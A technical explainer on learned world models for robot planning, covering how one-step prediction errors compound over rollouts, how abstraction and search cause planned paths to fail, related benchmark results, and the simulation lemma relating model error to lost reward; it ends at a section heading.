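# Compounding error in learned world models and the failure of planned paths

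## Learned world models and how a planner uses them

A learned world model is a program, fitted to recorded experience, that predicts what will happen when an agent such as a robot takes a given action. The agent can use the model to compare courses of action and choose the one with the best predicted outcome before acting in its actual environment, which may be the physical world or a simulator that stands in for it. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small models of reality.

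Planning inside a model saves time and avoids wear and accidents, but a path that works in the model often fails in the real environment. The best-known cause is compounding error, in which each simulated step starts from the slightly wrong result of the step before, so the prediction drifts from what would really happen. Two other causes are easy to confuse with it, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the parts of a world model and the planner that searches it.

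### States, actions and rewards

Planning research usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The *state* s describes everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next, such as where each object is and how fast it is moving. The agent picks an *action* a, and the *transition function* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number such as 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the agent tries to maximize the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) sets γ to 0.997, so a reward 230 steps away counts half as much as an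 immediate one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent an action for every state it might encounter.

A robot with a camera observes only part of the state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) therefore starts from the partially observable version of the process, in which the agent has to infer the hidden state from its observations so far.

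An example with two rooms joined by one door shows most of what can go wrong. A robot stands in the left-hand room, 1.5 metres from the dividing wall, and its goal is directly opposite, 1.5 metres behind the wall. The only door is narrow and 2 metres further along the wall. The robot moves at most half a metre per step. The goal is 3 metres away in a straight line, or six steps. The actual route is 2.5 metres to the door and another 2.5 metres to the goal, or ten steps.

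Researchers use the same layout as a benchmark, under the names Wall and TwoRoom, and the best models now do very well on it. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% success. But the usual test is fairly easy. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the goal lies 25 steps ahead on a recorded trajectory. These trajectories average 92 steps, so a task may not require passing through the door.

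### From recordings to rollouts

The robot starts without the transition function. What it has is a store of recordings: runs of observations, with the action taken at each moment. From these, training produces a one-step transition model f, a neural network whose output f(sₜ, aₜ) comes close, on average, to the state sₜ₊₁ that really followed. In reinforcement learning "world model" often means just this function together with a predictor of reward, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models*. To look further ahead, the planner applies f to its own output:

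ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₀),  ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₁),  ŝ₃ = f(ŝ₂, a₂), …

The hat marks a prediction, and the whole chain is called a *rollout*. Only the first step of a rollout starts from a true state. One-step training uses only true states as inputs, so it doesn't train the network on the predicted states it receives at every later step.

Camera images hold too much detail for this to work well directly. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, most of them irrelevant to where the robot can go. Many world models therefore begin with an *encoder*, a network that turns the observation oₜ into a shorter list of learned features, the *latent state* zₜ. The transition model then works on latent states alone. LeWorldModel, the system of Maes and colleagues, squeezes each frame into 192 numbers, and its training minimises the squared distance between the predicted next latent state and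 the encoding of the frame that really came next:

‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

If this loss is used alone, the encoder can minimize it by mapping every image to the same vector, which makes prediction perfect but the model useless. LeWorldModel prevents this collapse with a second loss term that spreads out the latent vectors. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses DINOv2, an existing image network, as a fixed encoder and trains only the transition model.

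How often a planner succeeds depends heavily on the encoder. Zhou and colleagues tested the same planner with several encoders on 50 tasks in the two-room layout. It reached the goal in 96% of them with separate DINOv2 features for each patch of the image, 58% with a single summary vector from the same network, and 12% with a summary vector from a standard image classifier. They attribute the lower scores to summary vectors losing spatial detail that a planner needs.

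A latent vector is one kind of *abstraction*, a mapping from detailed states to fewer or simpler ones. A designer can make a coarser abstraction by dividing the floor into one-metre squares and treating all positions within a square as the same state. Another coarse abstraction is a graph with a node for each landmark and an edge wherever the robot is thought to be able to get from one landmark to the next. A planner can also abstract over time by treating several actions as a single step, called a *skill*, such as "go to the door". With a node at the door, or a skill for reaching it, the ten-step problem of the two rooms shrinks to two steps.

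### One planning cycle

Given a picture of the goal, a planner of the DINO-WM type goes through the following cycle.

1. Encode the current camera image as z₀ and the goal image as g.
2. Propose a batch of action sequences, each h steps long.
3. Roll each sequence out through the transition model to a final predicted latent state ẑₕ.
4. Score each sequence by its cost C = ‖ẑₕ − g‖², the squared distance from the goal. Lower is better.
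5. Use the scores to propose better sequences, and repeat until the computing budget runs out.
6. Carry out some or all of the best sequence, take a new image, and return to the first step.

Here the planner uses distance in latent space instead of a reward and ranks plans by that distance alone, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out.

The planning horizon, h, determines whether the robot in the two rooms finds the door. Suppose the model is flawless and latent distance equals straight-line distance across the floor. With a horizon of five steps, the best plan takes the robot up to the wall and leaves it there, 1.5 metres from the goal, because five steps towards the door would end 2.5 metres away. The detour first becomes the better plan at eight steps, when it ends 1 metre from the goal. The planner therefore needs long rollouts, but these are hard to use, according to *V-JEPA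 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), because prediction gets less accurate as the rollout lengthens and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. If the robot has eight directions to choose from, there are about 33,000 possible sequences of five steps and about a billion of ten.

Rolling out a billion action sequences for one decision is impractical, so planners sample. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) draws sequences from a bell curve, keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost, shifts and narrows the curve to fit them, and draws again. For a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences, keep 30, and repeat this 30 times, for a total of 9,000 rollouts per plan. CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and it works less well as the number of action values to choose grows.

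In *gradient-based planning*, the planner calculates how the cost would change with each action, which it can do because the transition model is a neural network. It then adjusts all the actions to lower the cost, a ← a − η ∂C/∂a, where η sets the size of the adjustment. The method can get stuck at any local minimum of the cost, such as the spot against the wall. When Zhou and colleagues tested it with no correction along the way, it solved 28% of the block-pushing tasks, compared with 86% for CEM.

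A planner can search a graph of places without sampling or gradients. Shortest-path algorithms such as Dijkstra's extend the shortest route found so far, node by node, until they reach the goal. The route they return is provably the shortest in the graph, but the robot may not be able to drive it.

An agent can carry out its whole plan without observing again, or it can carry out the first part, observe, and plan again. The second approach is called *replanning*, or model predictive control. It helps a great deal in simple navigation, and in the two-room layout it raised DINO-WM's success rate from 74% to 96%. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed two models through 600 episodes in the two rooms and a simple maze, and counted 179 failures after the first plan but only 33 after two more rounds. Each new round starts from a fresh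 observation, which removes the accumulated prediction error, and gives the planner another chance to find a good plan if its last search missed one. They found much less benefit in block-pushing, where one model's failures fell only from 23 to 19 in 150 episodes. Replanning doesn't help when every new plan repeats the same mistake; for example, a robot that plans only five steps ahead will stay at the wall however often it replans.

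### Systems in use in 2026

The best-known systems differ in what they encode and in how they get from model to action.

| System | Latent state | How it picks actions | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Patch features from a fixed image network | CEM with replanning | Zhou and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Features from a network trained on over a million hours of video | CEM; carries out one action, then replans | Assran and colleagues |
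| LeWorldModel | 192 numbers per image, from an encoder trained along with the transition model | CEM; carries out 25 actions, then replans | Maes and colleagues |
| Dreamer 4 | Compressed video frames | A policy trained on rollouts | Hafner and colleagues |

V-JEPA 2-AC controls real robot arms, and its action-conditioned part was trained on less than 62 hours of robot video. It also shows how much researchers do to avoid long rollouts. In a comparison with a video-generation model, Assran and colleagues planned only one step ahead, which took 16 seconds of computing per action. For pick-and-place tasks, they gave the robot pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, so people had already done the long-range part of the planning. The robot succeeded in 80% of attempts with a cup and 65% with a box. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales up the same type of model and keeps the same cycle.

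Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer 4's policy in advance, using reinforcement learning on rollouts inside the world model. A second network estimates the discounted reward still to come after each rollout ends. Once trained, the policy acts without any search. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, after learning only from recordings. This is strong evidence that learned models can be useful for long tasks. However, a policy trained on inaccurate rollouts can still learn the wrong behavior, a risk that *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) raises for the whole Dreamer family.

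### Three sources of failure

An attempt may fail because the search missed a good plan that the model would have scored well. Yin and colleagues tested for this by using a better-designed version of CEM with the same models and the same number of rollouts. In the two-room layout, DINO-WM's failures fell from 13 to 2 in 150 episodes. A poor planner can therefore make a model look much worse than it is. Even when the search finds a path that looks good in the model, that path can fail outside it in three ways.

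Prediction error can grow along the rollout. The robot's predicted position might be off by 2 centimetres after one step and by half a metre after five, so that the simulated robot passes through the doorway while the real one hits the frame. This can happen without any search. Running a recorded sequence of actions through the model and comparing the result with the recording is enough to reveal it.

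The abstraction may omit a detail that the path depends on. If one of the one-metre squares straddles the wall, the map includes a route through the wall that doesn't exist. More accurate prediction doesn't solve this problem. If an encoder maps every image to the same vector, the model can predict that vector perfectly, but the planner can't distinguish one room from the other. Milder losses are common. When Maes and colleagues turned their model's rollouts for a robot arm back into pictures, the layout of the scene was right but finer details, such as the angle of the gripper, were missing.

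Finally, search itself selects for error. A planner that compares 9,000 rollouts and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost will tend to keep one whose cost the model has underestimated, even if the model's errors average out to zero. In the two rooms, a single rollout that passes through the wall ends nearer the goal than any eight-step route through the door, so the planner chooses it. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example* (2026) treats such plans as the planning counterpart of adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a classifier go wrong. This can happen even with a horizon of one step, where no error has had time to grow. Searching more rollouts can help the planner find plans it would otherwise miss, but it can also make this problem worse.

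## How one-step errors grow over a rollout

For a fixed list of actions, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how far a rollout can drift from what really happens.

### The recursion

Assume for now that the environment and the model are both deterministic. Let f* be the real transition function and f the model. Both start from the same state and receive the same actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …. The real states follow sₙ₊₁ = f*(sₙ, aₙ), and the predicted states follow ŝₙ₊₁ = f(ŝₙ, aₙ). The error after n steps is the distance between them, e(n) = ‖ŝₙ − sₙ‖, with e(0) = 0.

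To relate e(n+1) to e(n), add a third point, f(sₙ, aₙ), which is what the model would predict if it could start this step from the true state. The direct distance between the predicted and the real next state is no longer than the detour through this point:

e(n+1) ≤ ‖f(ŝₙ, aₙ) − f(sₙ, aₙ)‖ + ‖f(sₙ, aₙ) − f*(sₙ, aₙ)‖

The term on the right is the one-step error, the model's mistake when it starts from a true state. Let ε be its largest value. The term on the left compares two outputs of the same model, one from the wrong state that the rollout has reached and one from the right state. How far apart they land depends on how much the model magnifies differences in its input. The *Lipschitz constant* L is the largest magnification anywhere, so that for any two states s and s′ and any action a,

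‖f(s, a) − f(s′, a)‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Putting the two together gives the recursion

e(n+1) ≤ L·e(n) + ε

Each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most ε. Starting from zero, the limit is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. This is a geometric series, and its sum is

e(n) ≤ ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply nε when L is exactly 1. With ε = 0.01, which would be one centimetre if the state is a position in metres, the limits are as follows.

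| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

When L is below 1, old errors shrink at each step, so the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), here 0.1. When L is above 1, they grow, and the oldest errors eventually make up the largest part of the total. At L = 1.1, a one-centimetre error at the first step grows to more than a metre by step 50.

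A more accurate model therefore helps much less in an unstable setting. If a planner can tolerate an error of 0.5, cutting ε to a tenth at L = 1 extends the usable rollout from 50 steps to 500. At L = 1.1, the same improvement extends it from 18 steps to 41.

In the two-room example, the robot's predicted position was off by 2 centimetres after one step and by half a metre after five. Growth that fast requires an L of about 1.9 or more, which is quite possible near obstacles. Two robots that approach the door frame a centimetre apart can finish the step half a metre apart, a magnification of 50, if one gets through and the other hits the frame.

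### Models that predict probabilities

Most environments involve some chance, and many world models output a probability distribution over next states. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) extends the recursion to this case, measuring error by the *Wasserstein distance* between the predicted and real distributions. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one heap into the other.

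They chose the Wasserstein distance over two common alternatives because it assigns a small error to a nearly correct model. In their example, the real environment shifts the state up or down at random by c₁, while the model shifts it by c₂. The Wasserstein distance between the outcomes is |c₁ − c₂|. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite unless c₁ and c₂ match exactly, and the total variation distance is 1 whenever the outcomes don't overlap, however close together they are.

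Let Δ be the largest one-step Wasserstein error over all states and actions. The theorem of Asadi and colleagues then limits the error after n steps to

δ(n) ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

This is the same geometric series, except that K is the smaller of two Lipschitz constants, the model's and the real environment's. The environment's constant can be used because the derivation also works with f*(ŝₙ, aₙ) as the third point, the state the real environment would reach from the predicted state. If the environment shrinks differences between states, the total error stays bounded even when the model magnifies them, as long as the model is accurate to within Δ everywhere.

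The theorem suggests that keeping the model's constant L small may help. Asadi and colleagues tried this by capping the size of the network's weights. They trained models with different caps, trained a policy inside each model, and then tested the policies in the actual task. An intermediate cap worked best in both Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and Pendulum. This makes sense for a balancing task, because a pole that starts to tip will tip further, and a model with a very small L can't reproduce that motion, so its one-step error increases.

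### Why actual errors are often smaller

All these formulas give upper limits, and the actual error in a rollout can be much smaller. Asadi and colleagues show in their appendix that the limit is exact for a simple linear case, where the real environment multiplies the state by K and the model multiplies it by K and then adds Δ. The model's errors all go in the same direction, so they never cancel. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, with L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the typical total error would grow with the square root of the number of steps and reach about 0.07 after 50 steps, instead of 0.5.

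L is also a worst case, set by the place where the model magnifies differences most, and a rollout may never go near it. Errors can't exceed the size of the space either, so a limit of 11.6 metres gives no information in a room 4 metres across.

### States outside the training data

The formulas can also underestimate the error because of how researchers estimate ε. The theorem requires the largest one-step error over every state and action, but researchers usually have only an average error on recordings they held back from training. Those recordings don't cover every state and action.

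A rollout departs from those situations in two ways. The planner proposes action sequences that nobody tried, and these may take the robot to places where it has never been. The predicted states also drift away from the real ones, so the network soon receives inputs that no camera could have produced, such as a robot halfway inside a wall. One-step training does not prepare the network for such inputs. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *distribution shift*.

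This creates a feedback loop, which the recursion can describe. Suppose the environment's own constant is 0.9, so that it damps out differences. Suppose also that the model's one-step error is 0.01 on familiar states but rises by 0.2 for every unit of distance between the predicted state and the real one. Then

e(n+1) ≤ 0.9·e(n) + 0.01 + 0.2·e(n) = 1.1·e(n) + 0.01

The upper limit on the error after 50 steps rises from 0.1 to 11.6, even though the environment is stable and a test on recorded states would still show a one-step error of 0.01. One response is to train the model on its own predictions, which a later section covers.

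### Stable and unstable systems

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured error growth in simulated systems whose stability they could set exactly. The state consisted of three numbers and changed according to

sₜ₊₁ = A·sₜ + B·aₜ + noise

The matrix A had a chosen value ρ along its diagonal. This value is the matrix's eigenvalue, and it determines whether a disturbance dies out in the long run (ρ below 1) or grows without limit (ρ above 1). For each ρ, one-step neural networks were trained on one set of 100 trajectories, and their rollouts were compared with another set.

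In stable systems the error rose for a few steps and then levelled off, which matches the recursion for L below 1. Among very stable systems, with ρ under 0.25, the exact value of ρ had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly as ρ approached 1, and beyond 1 the errors grew too fast for Lambert and colleagues to plot.

The errors in the stable systems were smaller than the formula would suggest. The entries above the diagonal of A were random numbers between −1 and 1, so even with ρ = 0.5 a single step could magnify a difference by a factor of 2.5. If L were 2.5 at every step, the formula's limit on the error after 50 steps would be enormous. The errors levelled off because a difference that one step magnifies does not keep growing in later steps. For long rollouts, average growth over many steps matters more than the largest growth in any single step.

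But Lambert and colleagues found that in most cases the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. On the linear systems, their neural networks were about as accurate as a model that always predicts zero. That prediction is usually close, because the state of a stable system stays near zero most of the time, but a planner can't use it to choose between actions because it is the same for every action.

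The error sizes in this experiment are also hard to generalize to other systems. The matrix B, which sets the effect of each action, changed at random between trajectories, so no model could have learned it. When the researchers removed the actions, the error dropped by a factor of about 100. But the curves kept a similar shape, so the conclusion about stability does not depend on the choice to randomize B.

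Other changes to the system had less effect on how fast the error grew. More noise made predictions worse but did not make the error grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 made little difference to the growth rate as long as the overall size of A stayed fixed. When A grew with the number of variables, the error compounded rapidly.

Results on robots were less consistent. Lambert and colleagues tested models on a simulated cartpole, quadrotor and Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target. The error curves for the cartpole and quadrotor looked alike, perhaps because both tasks involve balancing around an unstable point, but the arm's curve had a different shape. No type of model was the most accurate on all three. On recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor, models trained on data with fewer control steps per second predicted better over the same number of steps,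 even though each step covered more time.

In the robot tests, prediction accuracy also followed the density of the training data. The researchers measured the error of one-step predictions from true states at each point along the simulated robots' trajectories. The error fell as the controllers brought the robots close to their targets. Cartpole and quadrotor spend much of their time there, so the data is dense in that region. A planner searching for new behavior will often need good predictions where there is less data.

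### Errors that feed each other

A single L treats the state as one object, but a model can predict several kinds of things at once, and an error in one can cause errors in another. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) analyses this for models whose state is a graph. The nodes could be software agents, tools and tasks, and the edges could record which agent calls which tool. Some of these models keep the edges fixed and predict only how the nodes change, while others predict changes in both.

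If the edges can change, an error about a node may lead the model to predict a wrong edge, and the wrong edge then passes information to the wrong node at the next step. The recursion becomes a pair, with x(n) for the node error and y(n) for the edge error:

x(n+1) ≤ L₁·x(n) + c₁·y(n) + ε₁

y(n+1) ≤ c₂·x(n) + L₂·y(n) + ε₂

The long-run growth factor is the larger eigenvalue of this system:

½[(L₁ + L₂) + √((L₁ − L₂)² + 4c₁c₂)]

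If L₁ and L₂ are both 0.9 and there is no coupling, the factor is 0.9 and errors level off. Coupling of c₁ = c₂ = 0.2 raises the factor to 1.1, so two parts that are stable on their own can be unstable together.

For graphs with fixed edges, Song and Cai estimate the growth factor as the product of two measures, one of how connected the graph is and one of how large the network's weights are. They tried this on seven kinds of graph with 50 nodes each. The estimate was about 9 for a simple chain and 225 for a complete graph, in which every node links to every other.

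Growth factors that large would make errors explode immediately, but in most models they didn't. The median squared error after 32 steps was between 0.00017 and 0.0005 for every kind of graph, and lowest for the complete graph. In one standard graph network, the median error fell from 0.0018 after one step to 0.0002 after eight, then rose slowly to about 0.00027 after 48. When Song and Cai disturbed the node states, the disturbance quickly died out, so these learned systems were strongly damped.

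A few rollouts did diverge, including all three on scale-free graphs, where a few nodes have most of the links. The estimated factor for those graphs was only 24. Song and Cai report that higher estimates go with faster error growth across their runs. Even if that is right, the estimate is a poor guide to how large the error will be or which graphs will make rollouts diverge.

Their comparison of training data is more convincing. They tested models trained on graphs with fixed edges and models trained on graphs with changing edges, running both on graphs with changing edges. After 32 steps, the fixed-edge models had about 11 times the error of the other models, and they did worse in all 36 paired comparisons. This is a simple form of distribution shift, in which the training data left out something that changes during use.

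### Two minutes of robot video

The systems so far are small and mostly simulated. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests large video models against recordings of real robots. A model receives the first camera image and the full list of recorded robot movements, and it generates a video of what should happen. The researchers compare it with the recording. The test involves no planner, and the model gets no new images along the way.

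The main test uses 100 episodes of about two minutes each, in which an AgiBot G2 robot picks up fruit, hangs towels, pours water and pulls drawers. About 40% of the recorded attempts fail, which matters because a model that has mostly seen successes may show success every time. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit but the generated video shows a clean grasp.

The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and averages three parts: whether each attempt has the right physical outcome, whether the arm and objects are in the right place, and whether the area around them looks right. Duan and colleagues report it for the first 30 seconds and for the whole episode.

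| Model | First 30 seconds | Full episode |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 |

All five models get worse over the episode, and the full-episode scores understate the decline because they include the first 30 seconds, when the models still do well. If every second is weighted equally, Cosmos 3 scores only about 17 over the last 90 seconds.

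The models below GE-Sim 2.0 rank in exactly the reverse order over the full episode as in the first 30 seconds. Some of the gaps are within the margin of error, but the swap between Cosmos 3 and IRASim is not. Choosing between these two by short-term accuracy would therefore select the worse one for long predictions. This can happen under the recursion because one model can have a smaller ε but a larger L than another.

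The errors are also uneven within a single scene. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scores 89.4 for the position of the robot's arm and 45.4 for the position of the objects it handles. IRASim scores 78.8 and 29.1. Duan and colleagues find the same gap in every model, with every robot and with human hands. This is probably because the recorded movements nearly determine where the arm goes, while an object's motion depends on contact. A gripper that closes a centimetre to one side may miss the object, so small differences grow most at contact.

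GE-Sim 2.0 illustrates the difference. At each moment, it receives the gripper's intended position as a map in image coordinates. Its score for placing the arm correctly in all three camera views barely falls, from 97.5 in the first 30 seconds to 97.0 over the full two-minute episode, while its score for physical outcomes drops from 72.5 to 60.3. The arm probably stays accurate because the model is given its position at each step and doesn't have to work it out from its own earlier output. The model receives no such correction for the state of the fruit or the drawer. Duan and colleagues caution that the models differ in many other ways, and GE-Sim 2.0 had the advantage of pretraining on a similar robot.

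A mismatch in training data also seems to matter. For a second robot, YAM, the models learned from a public dataset with different scenes and camera views, and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 51.2 over the full episode. Its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds was 6.8 points, down from 19.9 on the first robot. The robots also differ, so the dataset may not fully explain the smaller lead.

These scores are not distances, so L can't be calculated from them. The score for physical outcomes is the hardest to interpret, because it comes from a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions about the generated image, such as whether the gripper holds the cup. In a check with 119 people, human preferences between two videos agreed with the benchmark's measures in 88% to 93% of cases, but a poor video can still score correctly on some of the yes-or-no questions. In the test with human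 hands, one model's score for visual quality around the hands and objects fell from 20.5 over the first 30 seconds to 8.1 over the full episode, while its score for physical outcomes stayed at about 56.

### The friction test

Some errors have little to do with small inaccuracies that grow. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) object in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that the term "compounding error" does not specify which kind of error compounds. They suggest that world models learn how bodies typically move but not how forces such as friction produce the motion.

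One experiment tested DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, on a simulated two-legged walker. DreamerV3 trained on normal ground and was then tested with friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times normal. In the physics simulator, which serves as the real environment, the policy's reward fell from about 650 on normal ground to about 200 at the lowest friction. The world model then received five observations from each kind of ground and predicted the rest of a 64-step rollout, about 1.6 seconds of walking.

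Comparing the two required a measure that reacts to slipping. At each step, the measure was the squared gap between the next state and the height and vertical speed the walker's body would have if it kept moving at its current speed. Real walking produces such gaps because each footfall jolts the body.

In the simulator, the average gap rose as friction fell, with a slope of −0.22 on a logarithmic plot (95% confidence interval −0.30 to −0.14). In the world model's rollouts, the slope was −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08), so friction had no detectable effect on the gap. Two more training runs gave the same result. The model did respond when the researchers added noise to the joint angles it observed, so the measure does work on its rollouts.

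To address the objection that a model trained only on normal ground can't learn about friction, Schäfer and colleagues trained another on the full range of friction values. Its rollouts were just as flat. This is their best evidence, but it isn't conclusive. The five observations cover an eighth of a second, less than one stride, and the walker may not have slipped in that time. In this version of the test, the difference between the model's slope and the simulator's was also too small to be statistically clear. All the evidence comes from one simple walker and one family of models.

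"Kinematic" may not be quite the right word either. A model that only continued the current motion would show no gaps, whereas DreamerV3's gaps were about 30 times as large as the simulator's over 64 steps. Most of that came from a jolt in the first step or two, after which the predicted motion was unnaturally smooth. The experiment does support the claim that these rollouts ignored friction. It remains unclear whether the network can't represent friction or just couldn't detect it from five observations.

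A test on recordings from normal ground would not reveal this type of error, however many steps the test covers. On slippery ground, the error would tend to push every prediction towards a walker that keeps its footing, and errors in the same direction add up fastest.

Schäfer and colleagues also trained a policy on rollouts of 64 steps instead of DreamerV3's usual 15. In the simulator it earned a reward of about 400, compared with about 955 for the standard version. They don't attribute the drop to errors in the model, since training Dreamer on long rollouts is difficult for other reasons too.

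## How model error becomes lost reward

The size of a prediction error is a poor guide to how badly a plan will go, because a robot may still reach its goal after a half-metre error but miss it after a one-centimetre error. Theorists look instead at the *value* of a policy, the discounted reward it earns on average from a given starting state. The *valuation error* is the difference between a policy's value in the model and in the real environment. The *value loss* is the reward an agent gives up by following the model's best policy instead of the best policy for the real environment.

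### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh proved the basic result, the *simulation lemma*, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They were designing an agent that explores an unknown environment, and they needed to know how accurate its model had to be before the agent could rely on it. For an environment with N states and plans of T steps, the lemma shows that the model can value policies to within some tolerance if the error in each transition probability is below roughly (tolerance/(NTG))², where G is the largest total reward possible in T steps. The allowed error shrinks only polynomially as T grows, so the amount of data the agent needs doesn't grow exponentially.

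Later work uses a simpler version, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε now be a difference in probability, not a distance. For each state, take the model's probability for every possible next state, subtract the real one, and add up the sizes of these differences. The largest such total is ε. An ε of 0.02 means that the model moves up to 1% of the probability from the right next states to the wrong ones. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward. Then for every policy and every starting state, the real value V and the model's value V̂ satisfy

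|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(2(1 − γ)²)

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the reward now and the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

The same equation holds in the model, with the model's rewards and probabilities. Let D be the largest valuation error in any state. The real and modeled values can differ for three reasons.

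1. The model gets the immediate reward wrong, by at most ε_R.
2. It gives the wrong weights to the next states. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so moving ε/2 of the probability changes the average by at most ε/(2(1 − γ)), which γ then discounts.
3. It values the next states wrongly, by at most D, again discounted by γ.

Together these give D ≤ ε_R + γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma. The transition error is divided by 1 − γ twice, once because a wrong transition can affect all later reward and once because the same error can recur at every step.

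### A tighter limit

With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 100, the maximum. Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly and has a transition error of 0.02. The lemma's limit on the valuation error is 0.99 × 0.02/(2 × 0.01²) = 99, so a model that misplaces 1% of the probability per step could misjudge a policy's value by almost as much as the maximum value itself.

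Lobel and Parr show that about half of this comes from the method of proof. The recursion adds a full-sized new error at every step, even after earlier errors have misplaced all the probability. If the total difference between the two state distributions grew by 0.02 per step, it would reach 2, the largest possible value, after 100 steps, but the recursion would continue to add 0.02 at each step.

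The *overlap* between the model and the real environment after t steps is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities of being in that state. It starts at 1 because both begin in the same state. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most ε in total. Then at least 1 − ε/2 of the overlap carries over at each step, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. With ε = 0.02, this lower bound is 0.99ᵗ, or about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. The bound approaches zero as t grows but never becomes negative.

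With no reward error, the overlapping part earns the same reward in both. In the worst case, the rest earns 1 at every step in one and 0 in the other. Adding up the discounted differences gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

A reward error changes the numerator of the second fraction to 1 − ε_R. In the example, the limit is 100 − 50.3, or about 49.7.

No proof can lower this number, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in one state and 0 in the other. In the real environment it stays in the rewarding state forever, for a value of 100. In the model it has a 1% chance per step of falling into the other state and never leaving, so the value is 50.3. This has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801. The roles can also be reversed, so that the value is 100 in the model and 50.3 in the real environment.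 This happens, for example, when a robot's model leaves out a 1% chance per step of breaking down.

| Discount γ | Transition error ε | Maximum value | Old limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 100 | 990 | 90.8 |

The two limits nearly agree when the error is small, because the old one is a straight-line approximation to the tight one. For larger errors, the old limit exceeds the maximum value and gives no information. The tight limit also depends heavily on the discount factor. With a transition error of 0.02, the model can be wrong by half the maximum value at γ = 0.99, but only by about 8% of it at γ = 0.9.

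### From wrong values to a wrong choice

The lemma concerns a fixed policy, but a planner uses the model to choose its policy. Suppose the model's value estimates are off by at most 10. The best policy is worth 60 but is estimated at 50, while another policy is worth 41 but is estimated at 51. The planner picks the second policy and loses 19. It could not lose more than 20, because a policy worth less than 40 would have an estimate below 50, so the planner would not choose it.

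In general, let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the best one in the model. The value loss splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The other two brackets are valuation errors, one for each policy. The value loss is therefore at most twice the largest valuation error.

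In the worked case, the limit on the loss is twice 49.7, or about 99.5 out of 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The actual loss can be far smaller. If a model underrates every policy by 10, it still ranks them correctly and the agent loses nothing. The loss reaches its limit only if the model underrates the best policy and overrates a bad one, both by the maximum amount.

### Why a shorter horizon can help

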